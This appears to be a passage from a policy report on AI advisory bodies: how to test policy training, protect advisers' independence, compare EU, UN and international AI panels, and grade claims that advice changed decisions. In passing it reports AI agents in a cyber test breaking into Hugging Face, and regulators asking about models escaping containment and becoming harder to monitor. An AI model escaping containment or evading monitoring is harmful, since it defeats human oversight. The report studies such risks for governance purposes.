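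A lottery of this kind also helps keep selectors' personal taste from deciding between closely matched applicants. Fellowship interviews are probably not precise enough to distinguish the 16th-best applicant from the 17th, so taste can already settle the matter without anyone noticing. Applicants should know about the lottery before they apply. A short course can promise those who lose a place next time, as the Evaluation Academy's waiting list does. A year-long fellowship can't easily make that promise, but it can offer to pay them for taking the tests.

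Governments can organise much larger trials. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomised 1,559 Pakistani judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first received an AI assistant and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and generic training on technology and law, and the third received only the generic training. This design separates the effect of the tool from the effect of learning to use it. A ministry that plans to train a thousand officials in AI could randomise the order in which they take the course at almost no extra cost.

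Organisers who can't turn anyone away can instead train everyone and randomise when each person is tested. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026) describes an online course in behavioural economics for officials in Latin America and the Caribbean. Researchers randomly assigned participants to take a seven-question test either before or after the course, and those who took it afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher. But if weaker students drop out, the group tested at the end will look better than it should. The researchers also compared participants with themselves, which reduces this bias. They leave the effect on policy to later research.

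### What to measure

A trial of AI training should give its comparison group something worthwhile to do, as the Pakistani trial did with the self-help book. The comparison group could spend the same hours on general memo writing. If the students trained in AI then write better advice about a model, the cause is more likely to be what they learned about AI than the writing practice or the attention they received.

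Both groups could make 30 forecasts about events due within six months and receive a Brier score. The questions should cover laws, company decisions and incidents as well as benchmarks, so that one surprise about AI progress doesn't decide the result. Both groups could also write the memo about the hospital appointments system, to be graded by markers who don't know who took which course.

Six months later, the organisers could run a modified version of the Pakistani policy choice. They would ask everyone how likely a model was to break into a hospital network, then show each person one of three tests, chosen at random: a sound test with a worrying result, an equally sound test with a reassuring result, or a badly designed test. If the course has improved judgement, its graduates should raise their estimates after the worrying sound test, lower them after the reassuring one, and change them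 little after the badly designed one. If they respond strongly only to worrying results, the course has taught them a point of view.

The organisers should register all of this, including which measure counts most, before they randomly assign people, and they should report on everyone assigned, whether or not they finished. The programmes should also agree in advance on what result would make them drop a part of the course, because once teachers have spent a year on it they will find reasons to keep it. Whether ministers act on better advice is a separate question, which researchers have studied by giving evidence to serving politicians.

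## Protecting the independence of advice

A well-trained analyst is of little use to a government if a minister can suppress the report, or if the analyst hopes to work for the company it criticises. Five rules can reduce these dangers by setting out who appoints the advisers, who pays them, who sets their questions, who may stop or edit what they publish, and how they record disagreement. Each rule has a drawback, usually slower advice or less expertise.

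### What the rules prevent, and what they cost

A minister who can appoint and dismiss advisers at will can choose people who already agree, and advisers who disagree will know they could easily lose their posts. The EU limited this power when it set up the scientific panel that advises its AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission chooses members through an open call with published criteria, and can dismiss those who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. Selecting the members took almost a year, from the opening of the call on 16 June 2025 to the Commission's announcement on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

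National governments influenced the choice too. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, says that member states had to approve the regulation and used this to obtain national quotas. Each of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants, so nationality could determine half of the 60 seats. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would all have an expert ready. He would have preferred researchers who had tested frontier models outside the companies that develop them. But a government will find it harder to dismiss a panel as foreign if one of its own citizens sits on it.

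Whoever pays advisers can steer them without giving an order. The EU pays panel members for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for warnings they prepare on their own initiative. A busy professor will therefore find it easier to answer the office's questions than to raise an awkward one. A small retainer would help. Paying each of the 60 members €500 a day for ten days of work on subjects they chose would cost €300,000 a year. But a legislature can't easily withdraw guaranteed money from a panel that does poor work.

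An official can also avoid bad news by not asking for it. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, can work on request or on its own initiative, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The AI panel has a similar right. Advisers who use this right freely may spend months on a problem that no official has the power to solve. A body could limit this by reserving perhaps a fifth of its time for questions it chooses itself.

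Without a rule on publication, officials can withhold findings for as long as they like. The Nixon White House tried this with the report on the supersonic airliner, and the Trump administration has done it with the American AI centre's model assessments. A good rule would set a deadline, such as 60 days, and let someone other than the minister make redactions, limited to a short list of material such as attack methods that work. Under such a rule, though, companies may share less with analysts, and officials may stop asking candid questions. The EU panel's opinions are public unless they would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is vague enough that the Commission might use it to hide an opinion that embarrassed it in a trade dispute.

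Advisers who can't record their disagreement have to keep quiet or go to the press. An alert that the EU panel passes by 31 votes to 29 should worry officials less than one it passes unanimously, but the regulation doesn't require the panel to report the count. The regulation leaves voting to the panel's own rules, which may include a silence procedure, where a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. A better rule would let any member attach a signed page explaining their objection and what evidence would change their mind. An official who wants to do nothing will quote a lone dissenter, so the panel should print the vote count beside the objection.

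### Three international panels

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, and AISI provides the secretariat. Bengio and a small team of writers prepare the text with help from other researchers. Experts nominated by about 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD then comment on it, but they can't veto anything in it because the writers have the final say.

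The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim version in May 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates between them. The 2026 edition sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as job losses or the concentration of power. Xavier notes that it calls the capabilities of AI models "jagged", because models that excel in difficult fields can still fail at some forms of counting. No treaty or law protects the report. The United States took part in the first full edition but did not back the second, and Britain could stop paying for the secretariat.

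The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the members from the secretary-general's list, over American opposition. The panel has 40 members from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports that they serve for three years and are independent of any government, institution or company. Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Its role is scientific rather than regulatory, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

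The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven subjects, including economics, security, human rights and child safety. It warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings that had broad scientific consensus. This makes the report hard to dismiss as one faction's opinion, but it may omit well-supported minority views.

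The panel's next publication was quicker. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By September the panel had published a brief on the incident, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The brief describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had given the same figures in August, so the panel probably worked from published investigations. The panel has no power to demand a company's records. Its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

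Members of the EU panel serve for two years. It is the only one of the three panels that can trigger legal action against a developer. Its power to issue alerts took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. The panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the AI Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

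At least 31 of the panel's 60 members must vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand documents, evaluate the model, request safety measures or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when it receives the answer. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses to obtain information for the panel, but not when it closes an alert. This is odd, since a closed alert is the decision outsiders would most want explained.

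Members may also struggle to judge the evidence. If 20 of them agree, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but only the member leading the task and two contributors may see the response. At least 28 of the 31 votes for an alert based on that information would therefore come from people who had to trust their colleagues' account of it. Restricting access protects trade secrets, but it gives three people great influence over the vote.

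By late November the panel had contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains that the companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel was still deciding the scope of its first studies. The Commission's account mentions no alert, although the Commission might not have disclosed one. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. Several alerts at once could therefore overwhelm the unit.

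| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Chair, writers and more than 100 contributing experts | 40, from 37 countries | 60, at least 48 of them from the European Economic Area |
| **Who chose them** | Britain chose the chair, and governments nominated reviewers | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | The Commission, after an open call |
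| **Mandate** | Summarise research on the risks of general-purpose AI | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Advise the AI Office and alert it to risks |
| **Final say over the text** | Chair and writers | Panel members | Panel members, but the Commission may withhold sensitive opinions |
| **First outputs** | Interim report in 2024, full reports in 2025 and 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026, brief in September | Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic |
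| **Late 2026** | Established, but without a legal basis | Preparing its report for May 2027 | Planning its first studies |

### Approving a summary line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control over its wording. Scientists write its full reports, which governments accept as a whole. But delegates from its 195 member countries meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room. If any delegation objects to a sentence, the authors suggest another wording, though they can refuse a change that contradicts the full report. Delegates and authors keep working on the sentence until no one objects.

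A government that has approved a sentence can't easily reject it later. In 2021 government delegates, including those from oil-exporting countries, accepted as "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, so ministers knew this was more than the opinion of some scientists.

Line-by-line approval can also remove much of what the authors found. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut almost 75% of the text on that subject from one summary. They deleted whatever any country found controversial. The full chapter survived, but few ministers would read it. The process is also slow. Delegates took two weeks to approve the 2022 summary on reducing emissions, after authors had spent years on the report.

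None of the three AI panels copied the IPCC's procedure of having governments approve text line by line. The *International AI Safety Report* adopted the IPCC's use of reviewers nominated by governments, but gave them no veto. The UN panel's members decide their own text, and governments discuss it only after publication. EU member states have a say over the nationality of panel members but not over the panel's wording. The UN panel could hardly have published its Hugging Face brief by September if the United States and China had first had to agree on every line.

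A panel could gain some of the IPCC's acceptance without the delay by giving governments two weeks to comment and publishing the authors' response to each comment. Governments would have less reason to complain that they had been ignored, and readers could see what each government had tried to remove.

### When an institute changes its name

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart have no statute of their own, so their governments can rename either one with an announcement. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when the British government renamed it. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber attacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

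The institute's work changed less than its name did. When Irving joined in April 2024, most of its technical work was testing for dangerous capabilities and checking safeguards. He soon spent most of his time on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) for situations in which people might lose control of AI. The AI Security Institute still lists alignment and control among its research areas, along with AI's influence on people and how society can withstand AI's effects. This is good evidence that it kept working on loss of control, but the list doesn't show how many people work on each area.

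In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. The department made it the main contact for industry on voluntary testing, and told it to look for security flaws in foreign models and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It continued to test for cyber and biological risks. But the centre may find it harder to report that American companies' safeguards fail if it also has to defend those companies abroad.

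The publication ban a year later did more damage to the centre's independence than either this change of name or the 2026 change to "super intelligence". To find out whether a renaming matters, a legislator should ask for the number of staff in each team, the reports published and the projects dropped, for a year before and a year after. The name can still affect who applies, because someone who wants to stop AI from escaping human control may not realise that an institute for "security" does that work.

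### Staff who move between institutes and companies

Industry can usually capture advisers without bribing them. A researcher who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to soften criticism of its safeguards, and one who has just left may share its assumptions without noticing. Several people who have led AISI's research came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI's predecessor, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that October, on condition that he did not lobby the British government for them until two years after he left office.

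These moves show an opportunity for influence but do not prove that it happened. Former employees may also be a company's best-informed critics. Jacob Hilton, who sits on the EU panel, used to work at OpenAI. In 2024 he signed an open letter demanding that staff at AI companies have the right to warn the public about risks.

During their term, members of the EU's scientific panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests, but the regulation sets no waiting period before they can join a company afterwards. Companies can argue their case without sitting on the panel, through a separate Advisory Forum that has one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views.

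Some ties are harder to classify. The EU panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, co-led a report for the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which all develop AI. Working alongside these people differs from working for their employers, and Europe may benefit from a chair who knows Chinese researchers. Public disclosure lets others judge whether the tie matters.

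A waiting period would reduce the temptation for institute staff but cost them money. A researcher moving to the top of OpenAI's 2025 salary range, $1.34 million a year, would lose $670,000 during a six-month wait. A government that imposed this without compensation would have trouble recruiting people who would already be taking a pay cut to join. Paying an AISI researcher on £145,000 to stay at home for six months would cost £72,500. That is probably worth it for people who decide what the institute publishes, but not for every engineer.

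### A small professional community

Advisers with no company ties can still have the same training, funders and assumptions as one another. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel, and sits on both the EU panel and AISI's advisory board. The UN panel makes much the same point about the "evidence dilemma" as the safety report, so a minister who reads both is at least partly reading the same argument twice, even if it is a good one.

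Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists Markus Anderljung of GovAI, which trains policy fellows, as a member. It also lists Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, two organisations that study the safety of advanced models. All three organisations have received grants from Coefficient Giving, which also funds fellowships in government offices. The same funder may therefore have paid for an adviser's training, the research the adviser cites, and the aide who reads the advice.

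Shared assumptions make a large panel less informative than it looks. If *n* experts make errors of similar size, and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the panel's average is only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent experts. For a hypothetical panel of 60 with a correlation of 0.3, that is about three experts. Doubling the panel to 120 would hardly help, but reducing the correlation to 0.1 would raise the figure to almost nine. A panel therefore gains more from members who think differently than from extra members.

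Defenders reply that the field is too small to exclude everyone with ties. People learn how frontier models behave by building them at a company or testing them with that company's permission, and few foundations pay for independent tests. Zenner says earlier European groups of AI generalists had mixed results because their members often did not work closely with the technology. The AI Office also recruited senior staff from the panel. Alessandro Abate, one of the experts named in June, had become Lead Scientific Adviser by the time enforcement began in August, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

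This is a strong argument against banning people with ties from any particular seat, but a weaker one for filling a whole panel from the same circle. Hundreds of people applied to join the EU panel, and those chosen include the philosopher Judith Simon, the legal scholar Michèle Finck and Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies misinformation. They may know less than Hobbhahn about how a model could deceive its testers, but they are less likely to share all his assumptions. A panel can give technical work to specialists and ask someone from another field to write the strongest objection before the vote.

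### A checklist for legislators

A legislator could ask anyone who proposes a new advisory body the following questions. On each question, a body gets two points if a written rule protects its advisers well, one if protection is partial, and none if it depends on goodwill. The scores for the EU panel and AISI are judgements based on their formal rules, and another marker might score some of them a point higher or lower.

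| Question | EU panel | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Does anything limit the client's power to appoint and dismiss? | **1**: open call and stated grounds for dismissal, but the Commission decides | **1**: an outside regulator checks exceptional appointments |
| Is the money safe for several years? | **0**: no budget of its own, and fees only for requested tasks | **1**: long-term commitments, which ministers could reverse |
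| Can it start work that nobody requested? | **2**: members may begin alerts and other tasks | **1**: it has its own research agenda, but inside a ministry |
| Must it publish, with narrow exceptions? | **1**: yes, but "strategic interests" is vague | **0**: it publishes often, but no law requires it |
| Must it record dissent? | **0**: the regulation leaves this to the panel | **0**: civil servants normally disagree in private |
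| Do rules cover ties to companies? | **1**: public declarations, but no waiting period | **1**: civil service rules can delay a move to a company |
| Must it include different schools of thought? | **1**: different disciplines, but not different views of AI risk | **0**: no such rule |
| Would closing it require a new law? | **2**: yes | **0**: no |
| **Total out of 16** | **8** | **4** |

The EU panel scores twice as high as AISI on the checklist but has produced far less. AISI can test a new model within days, while the panel spent its first six months getting organised. The checklist measures how well a body could withstand an unfriendly minister, but AISI has done most of its work under ministers who wanted it to succeed.

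Britain could raise AISI's score to eight without passing a law if the science department signed a public agreement setting a deadline for publishing findings and a procedure for recording dissent. The EU panel could gain two points by changing its own rules of procedure so that every alert includes the vote count and any minority opinion.

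## Finding out whether advice changed decisions

An advisory body can be independent, well staffed and busy without changing any decisions. Its annual report will usually list publications, briefings and the jobs its former fellows hold, because these are easy to count. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, wrote that he had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Congress did not then pass a licensing law.

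A count of alumni in government has a similar fault, because a former fellow may do the job just as the other finalist would have done it. A count of successes also overstates a body's influence. Suppose a body briefs 100 offices on a policy and 42 of them adopt it. If 32 out of 100 similar offices adopt it without a briefing, the body changed about ten decisions, but the count would credit it with all 42. Economists found roughly these proportions when they tested the effect of research on Brazilian mayors.

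### How to trace influence on a single decision

Most decisions about frontier AI are made only once, so nobody can compare one group of 100 offices with another. An investigator can still work through five steps to find out whether advice changed a decision. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 can serve as an example. It lets the federal government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release if their developers agree (PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026)).

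1. Fix the decision. "American AI policy" is too broad to investigate. The length of the review period in the June order is narrow enough, because Trump could have chosen a different number.
2. Date the advice. Advice that reached officials after they had decided can't have caused the decision. The publication date may be misleading, since officials often see a report weeks earlier.
3. Compare drafts from before and after the advice. The final order closely followed a draft from May, but the review period fell from 90 days to 30, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*.
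4. Look for rival causes. Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, writes Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Trump himself said he didn't want to endanger America's lead in AI.
5. State what would have happened without the advice. For the calls, the statement might be: "Trump would have signed a 90-day review on 21 May." New evidence could prove this wrong. Nobody could disprove a claim that the callers "contributed to the debate".

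On this evidence, industry leaders probably helped to shorten the review. But the account of the calls is second-hand, and it doesn't establish that any caller asked for 30 days.

Three grades are enough for most claims that advice influenced a decision. A claim is *shown* if records or people on both the advising and the deciding side confirm that the advice changed the decision, and the investigator can rule out the main other causes. It is *plausible* if the advice came before the decision, matches specific parts of it and reached the people who made it, but other causes remain possible. It is *only asserted* if the evidence is limited to timing, contact between the two sides or a general resemblance between the advice and the decision.

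Some real influence will never get a good grade, because an official may drop a bad idea before anyone writes it down, and a tactful adviser lets the minister take the credit. Advisory bodies can leave better evidence by asking officials, before each important briefing, to write down what they intend to do. If AISI had done this in April 2026, it would now be clear how far its test of Claude Mythos Preview changed the ministers' warning to business.

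### Mayors who heard about research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on whether research findings change what governments do. At a 2016 convention for Brazilian mayors, the researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor explained what earlier trials had found, showed the mayors a sample letter and gave them a short written summary. Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited.

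Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and they may have been keener on new ideas than those who stayed away. The researchers therefore compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, then scaled up the difference to allow for the low attendance. In the uninvited group, 31.7% of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points.

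That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 21 points. An invitation had a much smaller effect than attending, at about 0.379 × 10.3 = 3.9 points. The 881 invitations therefore changed policy in about 34 municipalities, assuming the places the interviewers couldn't reach resembled the others.

Hjort and colleagues also found that mayors who attended, and their tax officials, had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters worked. But the researchers could not rule out that recommending the letters without presenting the research would have worked as well. They point out that the letters are cheap, easy to send and uncontroversial.

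Few decisions about frontier AI have all three qualities. The closest parallel is a minister asking departments to turn on a security feature they already have. Delaying the release of a profitable model would provoke the company and its allies. A minister also often needs colleagues' consent, whereas a Brazilian mayor can do much alone. The effect of advice is likely to be well below ten points when a measure is expensive or contested.

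In a separate experiment by the same researchers, 764 municipal officials offered lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the results of studies on early childhood programmes. They offered more for large studies than for small ones, but no more for studies from countries with incomes closer to Brazil's. About a quarter did not change their beliefs after seeing a result. Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in the United States preferred studies from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational research. An AI adviser therefore can't assume that officials will notice on their own whether a test was run on networks like their hospitals', or whether its design was sound.

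### Congressional offices that worked with researchers

A trial in the United States Congress, published in 2021, comes closer to the work of a policy fellow. Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to a collaboration with researchers or to a lighter service that sent them public research summaries. The collaboration's staff first asked each office what it needed to know about child and family policy, then trained a small team of researchers, matched it to the office and arranged meetings. The researchers might write a factsheet, testify or comment on a draft bill.

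After about six months, the offices in the collaboration rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues (conceptual use) than the other group did. The two groups' ratings did not differ on its value for making specific decisions (instrumental use) or defending positions. Offices that have just received free help may give higher ratings out of politeness, so the bills they wrote are better evidence. Together, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 referred to research in some way. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the offices in the collaboration introduced a bill that referred to research.

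The wording could mean 23 percentage points or a relative rise of 23%. About 65% of all the offices introduced such a bill, so if the two groups were equal in size, a relative rise of 23% would be only about 14 points. The team also ran the programme it was testing, so a trial by other researchers would be valuable.

A bill could count as using evidence if it called for a new study or mentioned a statistical result. Most bills never become law, and a bill that counted might still describe the research wrongly. Such errors are a particular danger with AI, where a legislator can quote a dramatic test result without mentioning that the simulated network had no defenders. A trial on AI should have markers check whether each bill describes the evidence correctly.

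Horizon and TechCongress could run a randomised trial. If more offices want fellows than can have them, the schemes could draw lots to decide which offices to introduce to fellows first. A year later, reviewers who did not know the results of the draw could compare the offices' AI bills and hearing questions. Some offices that lost the draw would find a fellow anyway, but the researchers could allow for this as Hjort and colleagues allowed for low attendance.

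### How officials weigh new evidence

Officials can receive sound evidence and still give it the wrong weight. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at development bank workshops and headquarters. About 21% were policymakers and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects on school enrolment, then revised them after seeing made-up results with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals.

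Someone who combines old and new evidence correctly gives more weight to a precise study. In the simplest case, the weight on the new study is

*k* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the person's uncertainty beforehand (as a standard deviation) and *e* is the study's standard error. Suppose an official expects a security measure to prevent 20 attacks in every 100, give or take 10, and a new study finds that it prevents 40. If the study's standard error is 5, *k* is 0.8 and the official's estimate should rise to 36. If the standard error is 20, *k* is 0.2 and the estimate should rise only to 24.

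Vivalt and Coville's participants paid too little attention to this difference. They also changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. As a result, they could expect an effect almost 10% larger than someone who had weighed the same evidence correctly. The range they were 95% sure contained the true effect was 31% too narrow. Policymakers began with more confidence than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes.

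People took precision into account better when they saw a study's sample size instead of a confidence interval. An analyst briefing a minister on an AI test could therefore write "three successes in ten attempts" before "30%". The bias towards good news is harder to apply to AI advice because officials may disagree about which results are good news. A reassuring safeguard test is good news to an official who wants AI companies to invest, but one who wants a larger security budget may welcome an alarming result.

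### RAND and the October 2023 order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. The best public evidence of RAND's influence is a letter from an opponent of the order, Senator Ted Cruz, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. He wanted to show that RAND had too much power, but the order and Alstott's recommendations are both public, so anyone can check his comparison.

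RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also claimed some influence. According to the Washington Examiner, he told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action expected the following week. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order. Both statements could be true if his staff did the work. Cruz's letter also cites press reports that RAND staff supplied "substantial" drafts and that a spokesperson described their work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

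The dates make it hard to tell whether RAND's advice shaped the order. Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed it, when officials had presumably written much of it. If RAND was already advising them, Alstott may have told the Senate what his colleagues had told the White House months before. Or he may have recommended measures he knew officials had already chosen.

Other people were making similar proposals, and in July 2023 leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release. Cruz's comparison is therefore weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% probability that RAND shaped the order. If a match on all six points had a 90% chance with RAND's influence and a 60% chance without it, the match raises that probability only to 60%. If the recommendations were so unusual that a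 match without RAND's influence had a 10% chance, the probability would rise to 90%. These figures are invented, but they show why the investigator also has to read what everyone else recommended.

The order did not introduce licensing, which RAND's Matheny had recommended to the House science committee, though a president may lack the power to introduce it without Congress. RAND clearly took part in the work on the order, and it is plausible that its advice changed the result.

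### Horizon fellows and the GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips, and the Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill.

There is no public draft to check for changes, and no dated memo from the fellow. The bill's ideas could also have come from the Nvidia letters that Banks's office had already written with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. The fellow was in Banks's office at the time and may have helped with the letters, but they could equally reflect what Banks already thought. So the fellow's influence on the bill has been claimed but not shown. The office's silence when the Examiner asked about the fellow doesn't change that, because congressional offices often refuse to discuss who wrote what.

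Other offices that hosted fellows gave Politico more detail in 2023. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its AI fellow worked largely on a law about chips and science. Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said his fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had "limited involvement" in AI policy. These answers suggest that counting every fellow as an influence on AI law would exaggerate Horizon's effect. But the offices were responding to criticism and had reason to play down the fellows' roles.

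Most Horizon fellows choose between several offers, so some offices try to hire a fellow and don't get one. A researcher could compare what those offices did with what the offices chosen by the fellows did. The comparison would be imperfect, because fellows may choose the offices most interested in AI, but it would be much stronger evidence than a list of placements.

### The Mythos test and American vetting

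AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by early May the White House was considering an order that would give itself a formal role in vetting new models, and that officials had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans. The New York Times report in The Indian Express noted "some similarities" between the American ideas and AISI's approach.

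The model itself probably prompted these plans. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said officials were studying a process for models that create vulnerabilities, "just like an FDA drug". Sources quoted in The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) mentioned greater awareness of the risks from models like Mythos, and fear of AI-enabled cyber attacks before the midterm elections. Officials could have learned about those risks from Anthropic's announcement, before AISI published anything.

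They did not need a British example either, because the American centre already had voluntary agreements to test companies' models before release, and its evaluations could form part of the new process, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) explains that one option discussed in May was to put the National Security Agency (NSA) and other security officials in charge of the reviews. The final order gave the NSA's director a leading part in deciding which models are powerful enough to qualify, using a classified set of tests (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). AISI, by contrast, belongs to a science ministry and publishes some of its results.

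Security experts widely cited AISI's findings, and the findings may have made Anthropic's warning more believable in Washington. But the claim that they led to the American plans is unproven, because it rests on timing and a general resemblance. The White House would probably have considered some kind of vetting even without AISI's test.

The case for British influence is stronger in Australia. AISI's Jade Leung visited government leaders there in 2025, and the country opened its own AI security centre in 2026. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney calls AISI a template for other countries. She knows the people involved, but she helped to organise the visit and so has a motive to believe it mattered.

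| Claim | Grade | Records that could change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's advice changed the October 2023 order | Plausible | White House drafts from before and after RAND's recommendations |
| A Horizon fellow shaped the GAIN AI Act | Only asserted | Dated drafts from Banks's office, with the name of each editor |
| AISI's test of Mythos Preview led to American vetting plans | Only asserted | The April 2026 memos that proposed vetting, and the evidence they cited |
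| AISI's example shaped Australia's centre | Plausible | Australian papers comparing different designs for the centre |

### Whether AI companies change course

Analysts can also reduce risk by persuading a company directly, with no change in the law. Xander Davies of AISI says developers try to fix the weaknesses his team reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic list several of AISI's findings in their system cards.

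According to both accounts, AISI gave the companies useful findings. The accounts are weaker evidence that the next model was safer as a result, because a company can list a weakness without fully repairing it, or might have found it without help. Both sides also benefit from describing their cooperation as successful. On this evidence, it is plausible that AISI's findings led to stronger safeguards, and this is more likely than any of the claims in the table.

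AISI could get closer to an answer by choosing some weaknesses at random and reporting them two weeks later than the others. Suppose it finds 40 minor weaknesses and reports 20 immediately. If the developer's next update fixes 18 of those and five of the 20 not yet reported, the reports probably account for about 13 of the repairs. AISI would have to leave out any weakness that could cause serious harm during the delay.

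Decisions about release are harder to credit to outsiders. Anthropic had already decided to withhold Mythos Preview from general release when AISI published its results. AISI may have shared early results privately, but Anthropic attributed the decision to its own fear of what the model could do. Davies describes repaired safeguards but does not claim his team's work ever delayed a launch or stopped a training run.

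It is especially important to date a training pause carefully, because the company usually learns about a dangerous incident before outsiders do. If a developer stops training on Monday and an outside investigator reports on Friday, the report did not cause the pause. It could still affect when training resumes and with what safeguards. Companies could help show whether it did by publishing the conditions for resuming that they set on the day of the pause, and then any they added after the outside report.

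### Do experts persuade governments, or do governments pick experts?

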